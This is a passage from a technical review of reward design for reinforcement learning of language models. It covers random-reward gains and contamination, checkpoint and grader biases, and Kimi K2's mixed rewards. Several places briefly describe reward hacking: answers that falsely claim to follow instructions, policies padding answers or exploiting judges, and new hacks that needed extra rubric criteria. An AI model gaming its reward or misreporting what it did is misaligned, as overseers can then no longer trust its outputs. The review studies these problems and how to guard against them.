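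Clipping may still play a role if contamination explains the gains. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping favors the tokens of memorized answers because those tokens already have high probabilities. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether clipping strengthens memorized answers or useful ways of working.

### Do stronger models gain from any reward?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

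They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because with random rewards the ordinary part tends to cancel out over many updates, while a small but consistent correction adds up. Their training runs are better evidence, and their results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues.

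Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. It gained a similar amount with clipping, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not show a similar gain.

This shows that gains from random rewards aren't limited to Qwen models. Contamination could still explain the gains, since both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

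Their theory also doesn't explain the gain. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, a correct reward gives the right answers a combined advantage of $n(G-n)/G$, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The theory measures how much of this advantage is lost on average when rewards are random. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so it is smaller for a strong model. But in both cases the loss is the whole advantage, so under random rewards the right answers have an average combined advantage of zero. The smaller loss could explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

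Researchers disagree about whether random rewards improve reasoning. Oertell and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that random rewards didn't consistently improve it and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of memorization by comparing the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with that of a version trained on uninformative or wrong rewards. They treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can alter one layer to see which answers depend on it.

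Yan and colleagues restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. They conclude that these layers trigger the recall of memorized answers and that later layers adapt to the signal.

The definition of "leaked" is a weakness because a model that learned to solve a problem, or only to format the answer correctly, would also go from wrong to right. In this experiment, the untrained model scored 78% on the leaked problems, so it could already solve many of them.

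Another test used a memorization detector trained on the activity in layer 19, and halved the activity of selected neurons in that layer only when the detector signalled memorization. Of 128 MATH-500 problems that had gone from wrong to right, the detector responded to 79, and weakening the neurons made the model fail on 19. The detector never responded to AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems. This suggests that memory contributed to some of the gains, but the model still solved 85% of the 128 problems. Because the neurons were weakened rather than switched off, the model may still have recalled some memorized answers. Other successes may have come from better formatting or more frequent use of code.

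Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Several of the proposed causes could operate at once. Whichever causes apply, a gain by a strong model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was informative.

### What to compare a reward with

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, how closely voting matches true answers depends on the baseline. Measured from the untrained model, voting gained 27.1 points and true answers gained 29.1, so voting achieved 93% of the gain. Measured from the run with random rewards, the gains were 5.7 and 7.7 points, or 74%. Subtracting the gain from random rewards is only a rough guide, because the effects of random and informative rewards may not be additive.

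A random-reward run should use the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps as the method under test, so that its result includes the effects of the algorithm and of the model's existing habits. A format-only run shows how much the policy can gain by presenting its answers correctly. Suppose a policy solves 70% of problems but leaves the required box out of 30% of its answers, right and wrong alike. It scores 49%, and learning to include the box every time would raise its score to 70% without any improvement in mathematics.

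The starting score also depends on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the *Spurious Rewards* team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claiming to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

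Testing several model families helps show how much of a gain comes from the supervision, because the models differ in behavior and training data. Shao and colleagues ran the voting method TTRL on ten models without tuning the settings for each one. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others. TTRL's large gains on AIME 2024 and MATH-500 came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many of those problems from partial prompts. RLPR's gain on Llama-3.1-8B is harder to explain by contamination, but that experiment had no random-reward run either.

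Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 use a Qwen model, some alongside other models. Gupta and Joshi warn specifically about results from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Their reporting protocol calls for more than one model family, random and format rewards as baselines, benchmarks newer than the model's training data, and a test for contamination. AIME 2025 was a fair test for Qwen2.5 but may not be for later models, because their training data may include it.

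The protocol also includes reporting results for individual problems and categories, because an average can hide losses. In one study of training without labels, which Gupta and Joshi cite, three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, even though their average accuracy with one attempt stayed the same or rose.

### Choosing a checkpoint uses labels

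During training, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and test them. If they report the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, they have used the test's answers to decide when to stop training. This matters most for methods that claim to need no answer key. A reward based on votes or confidence can keep rising while the policy collapses, so someone without labelled problems couldn't use it to tell which checkpoint to keep.

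Picking the best checkpoint also inflates the score by chance. Suppose every checkpoint has a 70% chance of solving each problem, so training makes no difference. On a test with 500 problems, the best of 20 checkpoints will score about 74% on average. With 30 problems, it will score about 85%. Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces this effect.

Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of steps in advance or by stopping on a signal that needs no labels. They can also choose the checkpoint using a separate set of labelled problems, but the paper should then count those labels as supervision, along with any labels used to choose the learning rate or other settings. Shao and colleagues report the score at the end of training, averaged over ten steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting scores for both the final and the best checkpoint, which shows how much a result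 depends on knowing when to stop.

### The evaluation has a checker too

The program or judge that grades the final test can make the same mistakes as the one that gives the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only how the grader extracts the final answer can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. That is more than the 7.7-point gap between random rewards and true answers in the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also found that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders, so copying a competing method's published score into a table can create or hide an advantage.

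Under their protocol, researchers should therefore report the evaluation grader separately from the training grader and release the individual verdicts so that others can check them.

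## How do released models combine sources of reward?

Most of the experiments so far trained a small policy with one kind of reward. A model for general use has to solve equations, repair software and write letters, so its developers need to combine several kinds. Their technical reports show which sources of reward they trusted enough to use in an expensive training run. The developers rarely publish how much each source contributed, because measuring that would require training the model again without that source.

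In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 set the pattern of combining checkable rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for general requests. Later that year, Moonshot AI used a wider mix of rewards to train Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters.

### The rewards behind Kimi K2

Moonshot describes its recipe in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The last column of the table lists details that the description leaves out.

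| Task | Source of the reward | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, logic puzzles | A check of the final answer | Whether a program or a model compares the answers |
| Competition programming | Tests | Whether passing some of the tests earns partial credit |
| Software repair | Tests from real projects, run in a sandbox | Whether passing some of the tests earns partial credit |
| Following instructions | Code for constraints such as length, and a language-model judge for the rest | Which model is the judge |
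| Staying faithful to sources | A judge trained to find claims that the context doesn't support | What data trained the judge |
| Safety | A judge with a rubric for the task | Which model is the judge |
| Creative writing, open-ended questions | K2's comparisons of its own answers | How a ranking becomes a number |

For instruction following, Moonshot added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed a requirement. An answer to the prompt about Paris might say that it avoids the word *travel* when the word appears in its second bullet point. Code would find the word, but a judge assessing a requirement such as a friendly tone could treat the answer's own claim as evidence.

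After supervised training, Moonshot tested K2 on each mathematics, science and logic problem and kept only those of moderate difficulty, because very easy and very hard problems provide little training signal.

Dropping problems that a model never solves also removes some that have faulty checkers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source models, describes tasks on which all four attempts failed. When the zero score was misleading, the most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the checker. Such a checker rejects every correct answer but accepts the reference solution, so running the reference solution through it doesn't reveal the mistake.

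The developers therefore checked each stored answer by substituting it into the original problem. If the problem is to solve $x^2-5x+6=0$ and the stored answer is 1, the left side equals 2 instead of 0, so the stored answer is wrong. Some of the zero scores were correct, though. On one materials-science task, all four attempts converted GPa⁻¹ to TPa⁻¹ by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying.

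An earlier stage of K2's training also uses rubrics, but to select examples for supervised training rather than to produce a reward. Moonshot simulated tasks that require tools, and a judge compared each attempt with a rubric. K2 then learned to imitate the successful attempts.

### K2 as its own judge

For open-ended requests, K2 judges its own answers. This takes four steps:

1. During supervised training, K2 learns to judge from public and in-house preference data.
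2. In reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a general request.
3. K2 then acts as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs and ranking them. Its rubrics cover the assistant's basic values, rules against reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request. Some criteria can be mandatory, and K2 decides how much weight to give the others.
4. The critic keeps training on K2's latest answers to checkable problems.

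In the fourth step, Moonshot tries to keep the critic accurate. Suppose K2 writes two solutions to an integral, and the critic prefers the wrong one because its explanation is clearer. A checker can detect the error, and training can then correct the critic. The answers come from the current policy, so the critic keeps training on the kinds of mistakes K2 makes now. Moonshot doesn't give the formula for the critic's update.

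Soft-SVeRL also trains its judge on recent answers, but it labels those answers with the policy's own votes. K2's critic learns from checkable results instead, so its consistent mistakes are less likely to become training labels.

No checker can determine which of two poems is better, so Moonshot assumes that a critic that learns to judge checkable problems better will also judge other answers better. The experiments with URPO give only limited support for this, because training without preference data improved the model's judgment much less than training with it. URPO used the checkable problems to train solving rather than judging, so K2's method might transfer better. But the preference data in the first step may matter more than the updates in the fourth.

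Comparing answers in pairs prevents the critic from raising every reward by approving everything. It also reduces the effect of one common bias. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists, among the biases of language-model judges, a preference for their own writing and difficulty with questions they can't answer themselves. K2 wrote both of the answers it compares, so a general preference for its own writing favors neither, although it may still prefer the one closer to its usual style. Pairwise comparison doesn't remove the difficulty with hard questions, because a critic that can't solve a problem may not recognize a correct solution.

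The finished K2 model did well on open-ended tasks. It won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the next best of the six other models tested, won 72.8%. A language model judges that benchmark, but K2 also did well with people, ranking fifth in July 2025 on LMSYS Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Self-judging can therefore be part of a successful recipe, but we can't tell whether it worked better than a fixed judge would have. Moonshot's account of the method includes no run with a fixed judge, and the models in these comparisons also differ in size, training data and much else.

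### Rewards on different scales

Combining rewards also raises a practical problem, because a checker might give 0 or 1 while a judge gives scores from 0 to 10. GRPO removes the difference within each group when it divides by the standard deviation. K2's algorithm doesn't divide. For $K$ answers to one prompt, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(r_i-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2$$

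where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $y_i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average, and $\tau$ controls how far the policy moves. The term for an answer is zero when its log-probability has changed by $(r_i-\bar r)/\tau$.

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and $\tau=1$, the update's target is about 2.1 times the current probability for the right answer and 0.78 times for each wrong one. If the rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the target for the first answer is less than 1% above its current probability. GRPO would treat the two groups alike, so K2's algorithm is less likely to turn small random differences in a judge's scores into large updates.

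But the size of the rewards now determines how much each kind of task influences training. If the critic's scores varied ten times as much as the checker's, open-ended requests would have ten times as much influence on the policy. The rule that turns K2's rankings into numbers therefore affects the balance between tasks, but Moonshot doesn't describe it.

Moonshot also sets a maximum length for each type of task, cuts off longer answers and penalizes them. This limits how far a policy trained on rubrics can exploit the judge by adding material to raise its score.

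Developers can also train separate models and then merge them. Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that began as five specialists, for software engineering, web programming, terminal use, web search and general tasks. Each specialist had its own supervised training and reinforcement learning. The developers then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to those answers. With this method, the rewards for web search and software engineering don't need to be on the same scale, but the developers have to train five specialists before they can produce the final model.

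### Other judges for open-ended tasks

DeepSeek used a model as its own judge before R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 gave feedback on open-ended questions, voting several times to make its verdicts more reliable. It averaged 87.0 on RewardBench with one vote and 89.6 with six, compared with 86.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Voting raised its reasoning score from 84.3 to 89.2 but left its ordinary chat score at 96.9, so the gain is weak evidence that voting improves judgments of writing. Voting also can't correct a consistent preference in the model's verdicts, whereas K2's updates are meant to do so.

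Another approach is to update the criteria. Moonshot's page on Kimi K2 describes writing a research report as a typical task without a checkable reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) presents a model for this kind of work, which searches for sources, cites them and writes a long answer. Its reward comes from weighted criteria written for each question.

DR Tulu's developers kept adding negative criteria during training to penalize new forms of reward hacking, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric methods. Adding criteria can fill gaps in a rubric, which a more accurate judge can't do. The survey also points out that when the criteria keep changing, a higher score may reflect a different standard rather than a better policy, so developers need a separate test that stays the same.

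The next table groups the released models discussed so far by the rewards their developers describe. The developers may also have used rewards they don't describe.

| Source of reward | Models and tasks |
|---|---|
| Check of a final answer | Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1, INTELLECT-2 and Kimi K2, for mathematics |
| Test suite | DeepSeek-R1, INTELLECT-2 and Kimi K2, for programming |
| Code that checks instructions | Tülu 3 and Kimi K2 |
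| Separately trained reward model or judge | DeepSeek-R1, for general requests; Kimi K2, for faithfulness |
| Rubric for each prompt | DR Tulu, for research reports; Kimi K2, for some requests |
| The model's own judgment | DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, for open-ended requests |

None of these developers describes using a vote or the model's confidence as the only reward for a whole class of tasks. DeepSeek and Moonshot let a model judge itself, but both had evidence about its judgment. DeepSeek's came from a benchmark, and Moonshot's came from preference data and checkable problems.

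Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train its newest model on general, coding and agentic tasks (*Kimi K3*, 2026). The agentic tasks are long ones that the model carries out with tools.

### Does a mixture beat a single reward?

Chen, Han and colleagues cite a study of scientific reasoning that used automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones. They report that the combination did better than either reward alone, but they give no figures. A more detailed comparison, which used a reward model instead of rubrics, was less favorable to combining rewards.

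Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time. They varied the prompts and the reward separately and kept the algorithm the same. The prompts were competition mathematics problems and general chat requests. The 8-billion-parameter reward model used no reference answers.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
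|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Checker for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

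One policy was trained only on mathematics with the checker, another only on chat with the reward model, and a third with both rewards. The third policy outperformed the other two on only one of nine benchmarks, MATH-500, where it solved six more of the 500 problems than the policy trained with the checker. On AlpacaEval, it scored almost 15 points below the policy trained only on chat. Combining the rewards gave nearly all of the checker's gain on hard mathematics and part of the reward model's gain on general requests.

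This comparison holds the number of prompts fixed, so the mixed run had only half as many chat prompts as the chat-only run. A developer who can get more prompts doesn't have to remove chat prompts to add others. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks, while open-ended scores kept rising as they added chat prompts. These results would favor a mixture with much more chat than mathematics, at least for a small base model.

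They use the two mixed runs to measure what the checker adds. Replacing the reward model with a checker on the mathematics half raised MATH-500 by 2.4 points and lowered AlpacaEval by 7.5. But only in the run with the checker, they also divided the reward model's chat scores by 20 to bring the two rewards closer in size. If two chat answers scored 8 and 12, the gap between them would shrink from 4 to 0.2, while the gap between a right and a wrong mathematics answer stayed at 1. The lower AlpacaEval score could therefore come from giving chat less weight rather than from the checker.

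Chat training worked surprisingly well for mathematics, given that the policy never saw a reference answer. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because formatting errors on MATH-500 were rare even before training, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. The starting model may also have mattered. Aggarwal and colleagues used a reward model from the same developer and gained less than one point on competition mathematics, but their policy was not a base model and probably had fewer easy improvements left.

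The open-ended scores come from a language-model judge, and policies trained with the reward model on more open-ended prompts wrote longer answers. But length and formatting don't explain the whole difference, because after correcting for both, the chat policy still scored 77.0 on ArenaHard, compared with 62.8 for the policy trained on mathematics with a checker.

The short training runs are a bigger limitation. Each run had only 60 rounds of sampling, and policies often begin to exploit a fixed reward model later than that. In a longer run, the chat-only policy could lose some of its advantage, and a checker that is harder to exploit would help more than it appears to here.
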